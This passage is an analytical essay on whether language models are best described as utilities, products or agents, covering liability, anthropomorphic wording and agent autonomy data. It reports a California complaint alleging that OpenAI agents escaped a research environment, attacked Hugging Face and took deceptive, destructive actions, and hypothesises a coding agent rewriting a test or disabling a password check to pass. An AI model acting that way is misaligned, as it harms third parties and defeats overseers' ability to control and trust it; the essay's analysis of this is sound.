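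In *The Manager and the Moron*, the management writer Drucker (1967) called the computer the power station of information, but added that the power station is "not where the money is". He thought the money was in the appliances. On that view, the startup with the coding tool should do better than the company whose model it rents, which may be one reason why model providers also sell their own coding tools.

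### A kilowatt-hour and a million tokens

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules of energy, enough to bring about ten litres of cold water to the boil. Producing one at a coal plant does more damage than producing one at a wind farm, but both heat the water equally well. The current also has no content, so it doesn't affect what text a printer produces.

A token measures only the length of text. Suppose a clinic uses a model to turn doctors' notes into leaflets for patients, and changes its electricity supplier and its model provider in the same week. The printer will work as before with the new electricity supplier, but the new model may produce different leaflets. It might omit a warning about alcohol that the old one included, refuse to state a dose, or add a lecture about smoking where the old one gave only the facts. Researchers can measure such differences in accuracy, refusals and values,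 which come largely from how each provider trained its model.

The price per token is an unreliable guide to what a task costs. Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 of them per leaflet, while model B costs $4 per million but reasons at length first and uses 8,000. A leaflet then costs 2 cents from A and 3.2 cents from B, although B's price per token is less than half of A's. If a nurse has to throw away one in twenty of A's leaflets and one in five of B's, each usable leaflet costs about 2.1 cents from A and 4 cents from B, excluding the nurse's time.

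Altman acknowledged part of this just before he mentioned the meter, when he said that the cost of a token depends on the size of the model and how much reasoning it does. Greenberger noted another part in 1964, when he called electricity "a relatively homogeneous product" and observed that a computer's user guides the computation as it runs. The supplier of a language model also guides the computation, through training, which is why electricity is a poor analogy for questions of liability.

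Pricing and liability depend on different facts, so a comparison can be sound for one and not the other. Prices have to cover a large investment made before the first sale, enough capacity for the busiest hour, and a running cost that rises with use. Power companies and providers of hosted models both face these costs, whatever customers do with what they buy. Liability depends on who contributed to the harm and who could have prevented it. If someone wires a lamp badly and it starts a fire, the power company had no part in making the lamp and could not have supplied current only to well-wired lamps. But if the clinic's leaflet omits a warning, the provider helped determine the wording by training the model. Altman's "whatever they want" makes it sound as if the buyer alone decided the output.

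The comparison with electricity works better for some other harms. If the model service fails and the clinic can't produce leaflets for a day, its complaint is much like one about a power cut. Even for the missing warning, the provider shouldn't necessarily pay for everything, because the clinic chose the model, wrote its instructions and could have had the nurse check the leaflet.

### Chip factories and operating systems

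Karpathy found the comparison to electricity too simple and tried two others. In one, he likened language models to chip factories because they require a huge investment and because fast-moving research and its secrets are concentrated in a few laboratories. Under this comparison, a lab that trains on Nvidia's chips is like a company that designs chips but does not manufacture them, while Google, which trains on its own chips, is like Intel, which has its own factories.

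The comparison with chip factories explains why so few companies make the most capable models, but it describes the models themselves less well. As Karpathy noted, software is easier to change and harder to defend than a factory. Anyone with the right hardware can run a copied model, whereas copying a chip factory requires building another one.

Altman prefers to compare the underlying science to the transistor. The transistor was hard to discover, but once people understood the principle, it was available to everyone, and the lasting advantages lay in manufacturing. He expects the same of AI, with companies competing on infrastructure, training data and how well a model fits into people's work. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison of AI to a utility, since customers who choose a supplier for these reasons are not buying a uniform commodity.

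Karpathy preferred the comparison with operating systems. He argued that language models are becoming complicated software ecosystems with other programs built on top, unlike simple commodities such as electricity and water. He also saw a similar market, with a few closed systems in the position of Windows and macOS and, as of 2025, Meta's open Llama models as the closest equivalent to Linux. He compared the model to a computer's processor, and the context window (the text the model can take in at one time) to the computer's memory. Typing into ChatGPT reminded him of typing commands into a terminal before computers had windows and icons.

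The comparison with operating systems describes the position of developers well. A company that writes software for Windows has to cope with Microsoft's changes, and a startup that builds on a rented model has to cope with the provider's. The comparison fits switching less well. Karpathy likened choosing between GPT, Claude and Gemini from a menu in the coding tool Cursor to running the same program on Windows, Linux or a Mac. Choosing from the menu is much easier, because programmers usually have to adapt a program for each operating system, while rival models all accept instructions in English. The problems with changing models tend to come afterwards, when the new one does the work differently.

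The comparison with operating systems is weakest on reliability. In Marcus and Davis's example, a programmer writing a browser could count on the operating system to return the file she had saved. But Karpathy himself went on to say that language models invent facts, make mistakes no human would make and can leak data when someone plants malicious instructions in the text they process.

It is also somewhat unclear which part is the operating system. In Karpathy's sketch, the model is the processor and also coordinates everything else. But when the programmer's tool fixes the login test, the startup's own software opens the files, enforces the permissions and runs the tests, as an operating system does on a laptop. The name probably fits the model and this software together better than the model alone.

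Karpathy's choice served his own interests less obviously than Altman's did. He was running an education company, Eureka Labs, when he gave the talk, and did not join the model provider Anthropic until May 2026, according to *卡帕西辟谣*, a Chinese news report (Yang, 2026).

### The computer utility of the 1960s

In a talk, Karpathy compared the present state of language models to computing in roughly the 1960s, when computers were so expensive that people had to share them. His summary of the talk, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, describes models as "distributed like utilities (for now)".

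Comparisons between computing and electricity were already widespread in the era of time-sharing, when a central computer switched between many people's programs so quickly that each person seemed to have the machine to themselves. Customers connected from terminals over telephone lines and paid for what they used. Many experts expected this to become a "computer utility". History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* recounts that General Electric's managers, who believed they had 40 percent of the time-sharing market, assumed that within a couple of decades a company with its own computer would be as rare as one with its own generating plant. In 1970 General Electric agreed to sell most of its computer business to Honeywell, though it kept its American and Canadian time-sharing operations.

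Distance was part of the trouble, because telephone charges made the service unprofitable once a terminal was more than a hundred miles from the computer. Meanwhile, 91 new companies introduced minicomputers between 1968 and 1972, so customers could own a smaller computer instead. The industry still outlasted the grand forecasts. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) shows that time-sharing remained a major part of computer services until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolescent. By then, according to IBM's *time sharing*, microprocessors were powerful and cheap enough for one person to have one.

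Computing moved from central machines to personal computers and has since moved back. An article in Communications of the ACM describes cloud computing as a second coming of centralised computing. In 2005 Nicholas Carr predicted that computing would move into big central data centres, and ten years later he judged on his blog, Rough Type, that he had been fundamentally right.

Novaknown expects the next shift to be toward running models on local machines. Its main evidence is that a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory can run OpenAI's largest open-weight model at up to 79 tokens a second, faster than most people read. A machine like this costs $6,699, or about $186 a month over three years, which is a little less than ChatGPT Pro, and it can also be used as an ordinary laptop.

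The same article says the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The model on the MacBook is further behind, because the strongest open-weight models generally need far more memory than a laptop has. According to Novaknown, the MacBook model is about as good as the best paid models were at the end of 2024, so it was nearly two years out of date when the article appeared in October 2026.

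A model that runs on a laptop may succeed even if it lags behind those in data centres. Early personal computers were far weaker than mainframes but won anyway, because they were good enough for letters and spreadsheets. A two-year-old model may likewise be good enough for summarising a meeting. But sharing a computer makes more economic sense now than it did in the time-sharing era. Telephone charges hurt time-sharing, whereas sending text now costs almost nothing. A data centre can also read a model's parameters from memory once and use them for many customers' requests together, while a laptop has to read them for one person.

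Quality also matters more in long tasks. Suppose an agent takes thirty steps to fix the login test, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 74 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent if each step succeeds 95 percent of the time. The gap is usually smaller in practice because real agents can often notice a failed test and try again. Even so, a programmer may have good reason to rent the better model for the login test and use the laptop's own for everything else.

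## The case for calling them products

The company that trained the clinic's model helped determine what the leaflets said, while a power company has no comparable influence over what its customers print. The case for the word "product" starts from that difference. A company designs, names and advertises a language model, and can still change it after release. On this view, the company should have the ordinary duties of a maker, which are to design the model with care, warn people about dangers it knows of, and fix defects.

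OpenAI changed ChatGPT's tone several times in 2025. According to Tech Digest's *OpenAI introduces user controls for ChatGPT tone and enthusiasm*, the company withdrew an update after users complained of flattery, then made GPT-5 warmer after users found it cold. That December, it added a menu that lets users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, which Çıtak (2025) describes in *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality*.

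### Products, not people

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington, has pressed this view hardest. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, two of its lawyers, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), argued that people should stop talking about generative AI as if it were human and treat it as a product. They say a model calculates likely words without any awareness of a message, so verbs such as "decide" and "understand" misdescribe it. They also think these verbs help the industry, because a system that seems to act on its own draws attention away from the company that built it.

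One of their examples is a mother whose son had become manic and delusional while using ChatGPT. She asked the chatbot to "self-report what went wrong", and it produced long passages that read as admissions that it had failed him. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji object that ChatGPT had only matched the language people use when they analyse errors. A reader who takes such text for a confession may feel that the party at fault has accepted responsibility, even though nobody at OpenAI has yet investigated.

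They suggest writing "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" instead of "the chatbot changed its mind". In Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie object even to "ChatGPT helps the students", because the phrasing hides the people who build and use the system.

EPIC has also put the argument into a model bill for state legislatures, written with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, *People-First Chatbot Bill*, 2026). The drafters compare chatbots to a charger that starts a fire and an airbag that fails to open, and the bill would make chatbots products under product liability law. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version in July (EPIC, 2026).

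The drafters mostly follow their own advice. The model bill forbids a chatbot *provider* to use words implying that a licensed doctor or lawyer stands behind the output. But the press release shortens the federal rule to a ban on chatbots "representing that they can provide" such advice, which makes it sound as though the chatbot itself were breaking the law.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji weaken their case by tying it to a low estimate of what the technology can do. They deny that models can act as "agents" in a meaningful way, and cite a report that 95 percent of business pilots had produced no return. That part of the argument is out of date, because some models now work for hours on a programming task. But their claim about responsibility does not depend on how capable the models are, just as a carmaker has the same duties whether its car is fast or slow.

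Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the argument to legislation. A statute that refers to a decision that "AI makes" treats a system's output and an institution's choice to act on it as one event. People also chose the training data, the objective and the score at which an application is rejected. Human-like verbs also make poor specifications. An inspector cannot test a contract's requirement that a system "see an apple", but could test one that states the image conditions and the tolerable error rate.

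Brookings therefore recommends describing AI systems with verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and keeping "decide" for people and institutions. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", a law would name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the thresholds it uses. Brookings acknowledges that "agent", "memory" and "machine learning" began as technical terms, and it claims only that the change would bring improvement "at the margin".

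Experiments can test whether such wording changes whom ordinary people blame. In a statute, the wording matters whatever the results, because courts have to apply it. The advice about "decide" works well when an official reads a score and then refuses a benefit, but less well for the coding tool, where nobody approves each of the thirty steps and the human decision was to let the tool run.

### Who decides how a chatbot talks

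A chatbot's helpful character comes largely from the training that follows pretraining. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes this training for the Claude 3 models. Staff listed traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model then wrote user messages relevant to each trait, produced several answers to each message, and ranked them by how well they fitted the intended character. Anthropic used the rankings in training, and researchers checked how each trait changed the results.

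OpenAI makes similar choices. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that how "alive" a model feels depends a lot on the examples, tone and boundaries the company favours in this later training. She wanted ChatGPT to be warm without suggesting an inner life, so it could answer "I'm doing well" to a polite question but should have no invented past and no fear of death.

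Several parties share these decisions when one company rents a model and another builds the application:

| Feature | Who mainly sets it | Who else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking as "I" | The model provider, through training | The application's developer, through instructions |
| Warm or formal tone | The model provider, as a default | The developer and usually the user |
| Apologies and small talk | The model provider, not always on purpose | The developer and the user |
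| Name and persona | The developer, or the provider in its own chatbot | The provider, by limiting what developers may ask for |
| Memory of past conversations | The application's developer | The user, if the application has a setting for it |
| One answer to each question | The provider through training, and the developer through the display | The user, by asking for alternatives |

The defaults are deliberate. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the company's standard style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Other designs are possible. When ChatGPT apologised in 2023 that it would not be able to help with a request, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman suggested that it instead explain that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. FlowingData quotes his suggestion from a New York Times report by Kashmir Hill. His version is clumsier, but it tells the user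 whom to complain to. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer the friendlier version. Hindi (2025), in *Robert*, reports that Lionel Robert, a professor at the University of Michigan, called users' dependence a problem but "good for business".

Some of the models' human-like behaviour is unintended. Jang admitted that ChatGPT apologised more often than OpenAI intended, and ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a machine-learning conference, mentions models that produced text about having tried pizza. These examples count against the idea that every human-like trait is a marketing decision. They are only weak evidence against calling the models products, because other products also have unintended faults, such as chargers that overheat.

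Anthropic partly resists the label. It denies that Claude's character is merely a "product feature", because the traits affect how the model handles new and difficult situations. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* also quotes the company calling Claude a "new kind of entity". The first point arguably strengthens the case for a maker's duties, because if the character affects safety, it is more like a safety component than a cosmetic feature.

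### The chatbot as a chosen form

EPIC treats the conversational form mainly as a source of misleading language. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that the form itself causes a chain of harms. It points out that much earlier AI, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had no conversational interface. In its account, single answers, hidden reasoning and ease of use make chatbots seem more authoritative than they are, which weakens users' judgment. Institutions then make chatbot use normal or compulsory, and large sums go into the data centres behind it. Alternatives become scarcer, so people rely on chatbots still more. Eventually, individuals lose skills and become isolated, while society faces job losses, pollution and concentrated power.

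The beginning of the chain has the best support. A search engine shows a list of sources that may disagree, while a chatbot usually gives one polished answer. Decades of research also show that people apply social habits to machines they know to be machines. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from several families, asked for a metaphor about time, all gave one of two answers. That is good evidence of narrowness, but it comes from the models and would probably persist without a chat interface.

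Some of the evidence that Ghosh and colleagues cite for chatbots weakening judgment applies to AI assistance in general, including the specialised tools they prefer. One study, cited for lost skills, looked at doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI software that marks suspicious spots on a video image. Another, on people's reliance on AI advice, dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, has more direct evidence. It reports an experiment in which people who looked for ideas with ChatGPT came up with ideas more like one another's than people who used a different creativity tool. It also reports a trial with 94 university students, in which those who used a chatbot designed to ask Socratic questions got higher marks for their research projects and scored higher on reflective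 thinking. This supports the claim that design matters, but it complicates a case against chatbots, because the Socratic tool is also a chatbot.

The claim that weakened judgment leads to compulsory use is supported mostly by argument rather than evidence. Some employers reward staff for using as much AI as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". But managers may demand heavy use because they hope to cut costs, even if they have no illusions about the chatbot's authority.

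On investment, Ghosh and colleagues document costs but do not show how much of them is due to chat. They cite an estimate that American data centres imposed $6.7 billion in public health costs in 2023. They accept that rising electricity prices are not unique to chatbots. The programmer's coding tool also uses the same kind of data centre. They also report that data centres increased American energy consumption ninefold in 2024, which cannot be right.

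They offer little evidence that this investment then closes off the alternatives, and two of their own examples suggest otherwise. Anthropic and Google both sell leading chatbots, but Anthropic's Claude Design lets people edit a generated design directly, and Google's NotebookLM works from documents the user uploads.

The evidence on the final harms is mixed. Heavier use of chatbots for companionship is associated with lower wellbeing, but lonely people also seek out companionship more, so it is uncertain which causes which. The clearest case is fake sexual imagery. Users could reply to a stranger's social media post and ask the chatbot Grok for an undressed picture of the person. The ease of asking plainly contributed to the harm, so the argument doesn't depend on the other steps in the causal chain.

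Ghosh and colleagues also rate five kinds of AI system against nine types of harm, and find that only chatbots built on language models are strongly associated with all nine. They give no scoring method, so the ratings are best read as their opinion. The follow-up paper claims more cautiously that the single-voice interface allows the harms discussed in the paper to reach the user, but is not their sole cause.

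These critics of the conversational product would prefer AI as infrastructure, meaning components inside existing tools, each with defined inputs, outputs that users can check, and parts that an institution can replace. They use the word for something they want AI to become, whereas most people who use it are describing what models already are. Much would then depend on whether users actually checked the output.

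### Whether the conversation is real

In *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, Christophe Denis (2026), a researcher at the Sorbonne, rejects the idea that a chatbot only imitates conversation. The usual argument for that idea is that a computer model of conversation produces no conversation, just as a model of a storm produces no rain. Denis replies that the comparison fails for activities made of symbols. A computer that multiplies two numbers really does calculate, and a chess program really plays chess.

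Whether conversation belongs with chess or with storms depends on what it consists of. Denis lists its elements as addressing someone, responding relevantly, taking up what the other party contributed, building a shared subject, and being able to change the direction of the exchange. Suppose a researcher asks for sources and the chatbot supplies a reference that doesn't exist. The researcher checks, objects and gets a revised answer, which a book could not have given. Denis concludes that this is real conversation, but insists that it is lopsided and doesn't prove that the chatbot is conscious or reliable.

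The hardest objection Denis considers comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom speaking involves commitments. Someone who asserts a thing can be asked to justify it, and someone who makes a promise can be held to it. A model can produce the words of an apology without being answerable for anything. Denis responds that chatbots have the kind of give and take in which each contribution affects the next, but he does not attribute to them the kind in which each party bears responsibility.

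This reply keeps the word "conversation" by requiring less of what it describes. A legal chess move counts no matter who makes it, whereas a promise needs someone who is responsible for keeping it. Anyone who thinks assertion is more like promising will say that the chatbot supplies only part of a conversation. On either view, if the chatbot cannot take on the commitments its statements create, the obvious candidates are the companies that trained and deployed it, which is close to what EPIC wants.

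Denis's argument is therefore compatible with the product label. A game against a chess computer is real chess, and the computer is still a product with a maker. His argument does challenge Ghosh and colleagues' complaint that chat discourages people from contesting an answer, because in his example chat allows the researcher to contest one. But Denis has no data on how often ordinary users do this, which matters more here than the definition of conversation.

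### A component rented to thousands of firms

"Product" seems to fit ChatGPT, or the startup's coding tool, much better than it fits the model that such applications depend on. A charger's maker can test it for its one use, but a model provider cannot list everything that thousands of firms do with its model.

OpenAI draws this line itself. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Spec, OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave, "describes the model, not the entire product". Memory, custom instructions and monitoring belong to the larger system. The same post compares AI to basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to impose few rules that developers and users cannot override. A provider could go on to argue that responsibility should pass to customers along with the choices this leaves them.

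Many lawmakers also have the application in mind. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona cover chatbots open to the general public and exclude developer tools and features embedded in other software. Another approach, used in Utah and in a second Nebraska bill, covers only chatbots that show certain signs of risk and have at least a million monthly users. Winters and colleagues define "chatbot" and "model" separately and put the duties on anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot. Separate definitions may not settle the matter, because a model trained as an assistant simulates conversation before any startup builds on it.

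The best reply is that components are products too. EPIC's airbag is a good example, since carmakers generally buy airbags from specialist suppliers. Takata, one such supplier, sold defective airbags to more than a dozen car companies, and the airbags were still considered products after they were installed in those companies' cars.

If models are described as products, each party can be held responsible for what it controls. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), firms that rent the model can give it a persona and change its defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the limits those firms set. Anthropic calls itself "ultimately responsible for Claude", while the firms accept responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. Suppose a startup builds a companion app, names the character, adds memory and instructs the model to plead with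 users who try to leave. The startup made those choices, but the provider chose how warm the model is by default and decided whether to train it to refuse an instruction like that.

The comparison with airbags is imperfect because an airbag supplier knows what its part is for and can test nearly everything that matters, while a model provider can test only a sample of uses. A maker's duties therefore fit best where the provider made the choice or could have found the fault, as with defaults, limits on what developers may request, and errors that appear in many applications. They fit less well after a company releases an open-weight model. The company still designed the model, but a firm that downloads a copy can retrain it to remove its warmth or its refusals.

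## The case for calling them agents

Calling a model a product directs attention to the company that designed it. People who prefer "agent" are more interested in what the system does once it has a task. For example, when the programmer's coding tool fixed the login test, neither the startup nor the model provider had specified the steps in advance.

The word "agent" had other meanings before the industry adopted it, and arguments about AI agents often switch between them. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) lists several definitions. In the classic definition from AI research, an intelligent agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to achieve specified goals. In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and in that person's best interests, as an estate agent does when selling a house for its owner. Philosophers and ordinary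 speakers also use the word for a being that acts on its own intentions.

### Three senses and three systems

| System | Acts in steps towards a goal | Has intentions of its own | Represents a principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that only continues text | No | Little reason to think so | No |
| Chatbot without tools | Barely, since it can only reply | Disputed | No, though it can draft a letter for someone |
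| Model that works for days with tools | Yes | Disputed | Partly in practice, but not in law |

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, can finish a half-written detective story, including the detective's plan for catching the thief. The plan belongs to a character, and nobody carries it out. A chatbot without tools comes a little closer to acting. It can steer a conversation, for example by asking a child easier questions until he understands fractions, but it can only produce a message and then wait for a reply.

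With tools, the same model becomes what *The Shadow Self* (2026) calls the reasoning and decision-making core of an agent in the first sense.

The industry uses the word more loosely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) finds it applied to many pipelines that connect language models to tools or data, and even to several models prompted to play roles and exchange messages. *Validity Is What You Need* calls the industry's sense "watered down" and points out that Nvidia, which promotes agentic AI, stands to benefit when companies adopt it. A stricter test is whether the model determines the next step. If the clinic's software always sends a doctor's note to one model for a leaflet and then to another for checking, a programmer has fixed the sequence, and the system is hardly an agent. The login tool comes closer to meeting the test because it has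 no fixed sequence.

Agency in this sense comes in degrees. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how rigidly a system keeps the same preferences from task to task, how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance, and whether it keeps trying different approaches when the first one fails. These properties are distinct from intelligence. A weak model that keeps trying new ways into a locked account shows more agency than a much stronger one that solves a hard physics problem in a single reply.

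It is much harder to establish whether any of these systems has intentions of its own. A chatbot's remark that it wants to help is weak evidence, because its developer trained it to produce remarks like that. The programmer gave the tool its task, but that doesn't rule out intentions, since employees also get their tasks from other people and still have intentions. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) judges agency by observable behaviour rather than mental representations, so its approach largely avoids the question. Anyone who thinks an intention requires consciousness will want evidence beyond a record of file edits. Some researchers deny that large models are agents at all.

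The legal sense of "agent" describes how the software works for its user better than it describes the software's legal status. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, define agentic technology as able to "take actions on a user's behalf", which is close to the lawyers' phrase, and a tool that replies to suppliers does much of what a human representative would do. But a legal agent is a person who has agreed to serve the principal and can be sued for disloyalty. It is also unclear whom the software represents. The coding tool follows the programmer's request, the startup's standing instructions and the limits the model provider trained into it, whereas an estate agent who acted for three principals in one sale would have to declare a conflict of interest.

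### Work that agents finish unaided

The case for the first sense rests on what these systems now do. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents completed tasks for its own researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. Task lengths in these figures are the hours a person would have needed, and the agents may have taken more or less time.

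| Estimated human time | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied even more with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 percent when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users.

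Agents therefore still failed or needed help on most tasks in both bands. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported a 75 percent failure rate for serving code. That figure is probably too high, since an agent may have finished some of those tasks after a person stepped in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

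OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better models alone. This matters for forecasts but much less for whether "agent" is the right word, because the agents completed the tasks either way.

Much of this work happens without anyone watching. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers each had agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, or about 46 hours, which is more than one person could follow. Running time is a poor measure of quality, though, and researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

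Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, although the measure relies partly on ratings that Claude generated. Codex is OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during 2026. They counted requests, so the figure shows what people now expect of an agent, not how often it succeeds.

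People still choose the goals. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, and the company says in the September report that people set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats self-directedness as freedom from outside control and the ability to generate one's own goals and means. OpenAI's agents have considerable freedom in how they pursue a goal but very little in choosing it.

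### A proof in 24 days

A project at the company Axiom Math shows this division of labour in more detail. Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of symmetry, and in the twentieth century mathematicians proved that their list of these groups was complete. The proof ran to roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The job took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines.

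People supplied much of this. They chose the theorem and gave the agents an initial blueprint, a map of statements drawn from published papers and books. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. But the output averaged about 1.8 million lines a day, or nearly 58,000 per contributor, far more than they could have written or even read. Most of the detailed choices about how to prove one statement from another must have come from the agents.

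The work also went beyond transcription, exposing 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed more than a minor correction. For one important result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, the project had to use a different argument from the published one. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* calls getting round obstacles like these goal persistence, although people directed this effort throughout.

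Mathematics suits agents unusually well because the proof checker Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. An agent's failed attempts use up only computing time, and people can rely on the finished proof without relying on the agent. No comparable tool can check a research strategy or a leaflet for patients. Lean's checking helped in September 2026, when Claude took 11 days to produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which needed 29,500 intermediate theorems. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University whose members helped build the platform for that project, describes a single tree of linked statements on which people and agents could work in parallel.

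### Choosing the route

People who favour "agent" think that "infrastructure" leaves something out, because an agent is given a goal and chooses how to reach it, which roads and power grids don't do. A road carries an ambulance and a getaway car equally well, and in both cases the driver picks the destination and the route.

Suppose the programmer says only that the login test must pass. The tool could repair the login code, rewrite the test so that it always passes, or switch off the password check that was causing the failure. All three satisfy the request as written, but the last would let strangers into the firm's accounts.

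A utility regulator making the usual checks could have found nothing wrong while this happened, because the service was running, the price was fair and the startup had the same access as its competitors. Useful precautions instead include limiting which files an agent can reach, recording what it does, and requiring a person's approval for steps that are hard to undo. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic, in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

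Agents do not always ask for help when they need it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at level two on an autonomy scale from zero to five. They could send email and run commands alone, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back to a person.

The contrast with infrastructure is imperfect, because some infrastructure also acts without a person directing it. Internet routers select paths for data, and automatic switches on a power grid disconnect a faulty line before any engineer notices the fault. But engineers decided in advance the few things this equipment can do and the rules for doing them, whereas an agent with a command line can run nearly any command a programmer could.

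In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over events that illustrate the risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental models got out of a research environment that July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI's models can take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks. An ordinary infrastructure failure, such as a power cut, would have stopped the agents. No court has tested the complaint's claims yet, but OpenAI's September report refers to the Hugging Face incident and says the company then paused part of its training to strengthen its safeguards.

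### Who disappears from the sentence

In their essay for Tech Policy Press, Bender and Inie object to any sentence in which the software does things, such as "ChatGPT helps the students", because it hides the people involved. They argue that such phrasing puts the automated system "in the driver's seat". Another of their examples, "AI systems need more and more power every year", leaves out the people who decide to build data centres. They also dislike "co-write", because it presents a tool as a collaborator.

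Critics of the term trace their complaint to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he has to show. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something. "Agent" is open to the same suspicion, and it would sell more subscriptions than a literal description such as "a loop that calls a model repeatedly."

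Bender and Inie would like people to describe what somebody uses a system to do, and to say what a model is "good for" rather than "good at". Under their advice, "AI agents proved the classification of finite simple groups" might become "engineers and mathematicians at Axiom used language models to produce a computer-checked proof". The second version is better because the first leaves out 31 people and their blueprint. But Bender and Inie also claim that such systems are likely to "under-deliver", which is hard to reconcile with the proof.

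Their advice works less well for the Hugging Face incident. "OpenAI's researchers used models to attack Hugging Face" names the right company but badly misdescribes what its researchers were trying to do. The complaint accuses OpenAI of running an unsafe test, not of setting out to attack anybody. Explaining how an unsafe test turned into an attack requires describing what the agents did with the access they had.

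### Predicting without blaming

Defenders of agent language can reply that they use it to predict behaviour, and that predicting what a system will do doesn't settle who is responsible for it. *Agents of Chaos* takes this position explicitly. When it says that an agent "believed" it had deleted a secret, it means only what the agent observably did and reported, and it uses "responsibility" only for people and institutions. It cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. For example, someone playing against a chess program predicts its next move by asking which move would serve it best, because tracing its calculations would take far too long.

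The programmer can use the same method. If she asks what would count as success for the tool, she may well foresee that it could rewrite the test, and forbid it from doing so. She is less likely to do this if she thinks of the tool only as a calculator of probable words.

In ordinary speech, people already separate behaviour from responsibility. They say that a dog bit the postman without excusing the owner, and they still expect the owner to pay.

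In its complaint, California uses the agents' behaviour as evidence against OpenAI. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. A company that knew its system was persistent and resourceful has less of an excuse for calling the episode a freak accident than one that believed it was running an inert tool. California also says that the models behave unpredictably, which is consistent with the attack being foreseeable, just as a kennel can foresee that an aggressive dog will bite someone without knowing whom.

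This reply shows that agent language doesn't have to shift blame. Bender and Inie worry that it does so anyway, whatever careful writers intend, and companies have some interest in letting it. OpenAI's September report says that "agents had compromised our research infrastructure", while the complaint calls the Hugging Face incident "OpenAI's attack". A writer can usually mention both the agents and the company, as in "Agents that OpenAI was running had compromised its research infrastructure", which is four words longer than OpenAI's version.

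Deserving blame takes more than pursuing a goal. On most philosophical accounts, a person deserves blame only if she could have understood that the act was wrong and refrained for that reason. A model can produce a fluent explanation of why it was wrong to switch off the password check, but people disagree about whether it understands this in the way blame requires, as much as they disagree about whether it has intentions. The law can make a company pay without settling either question.

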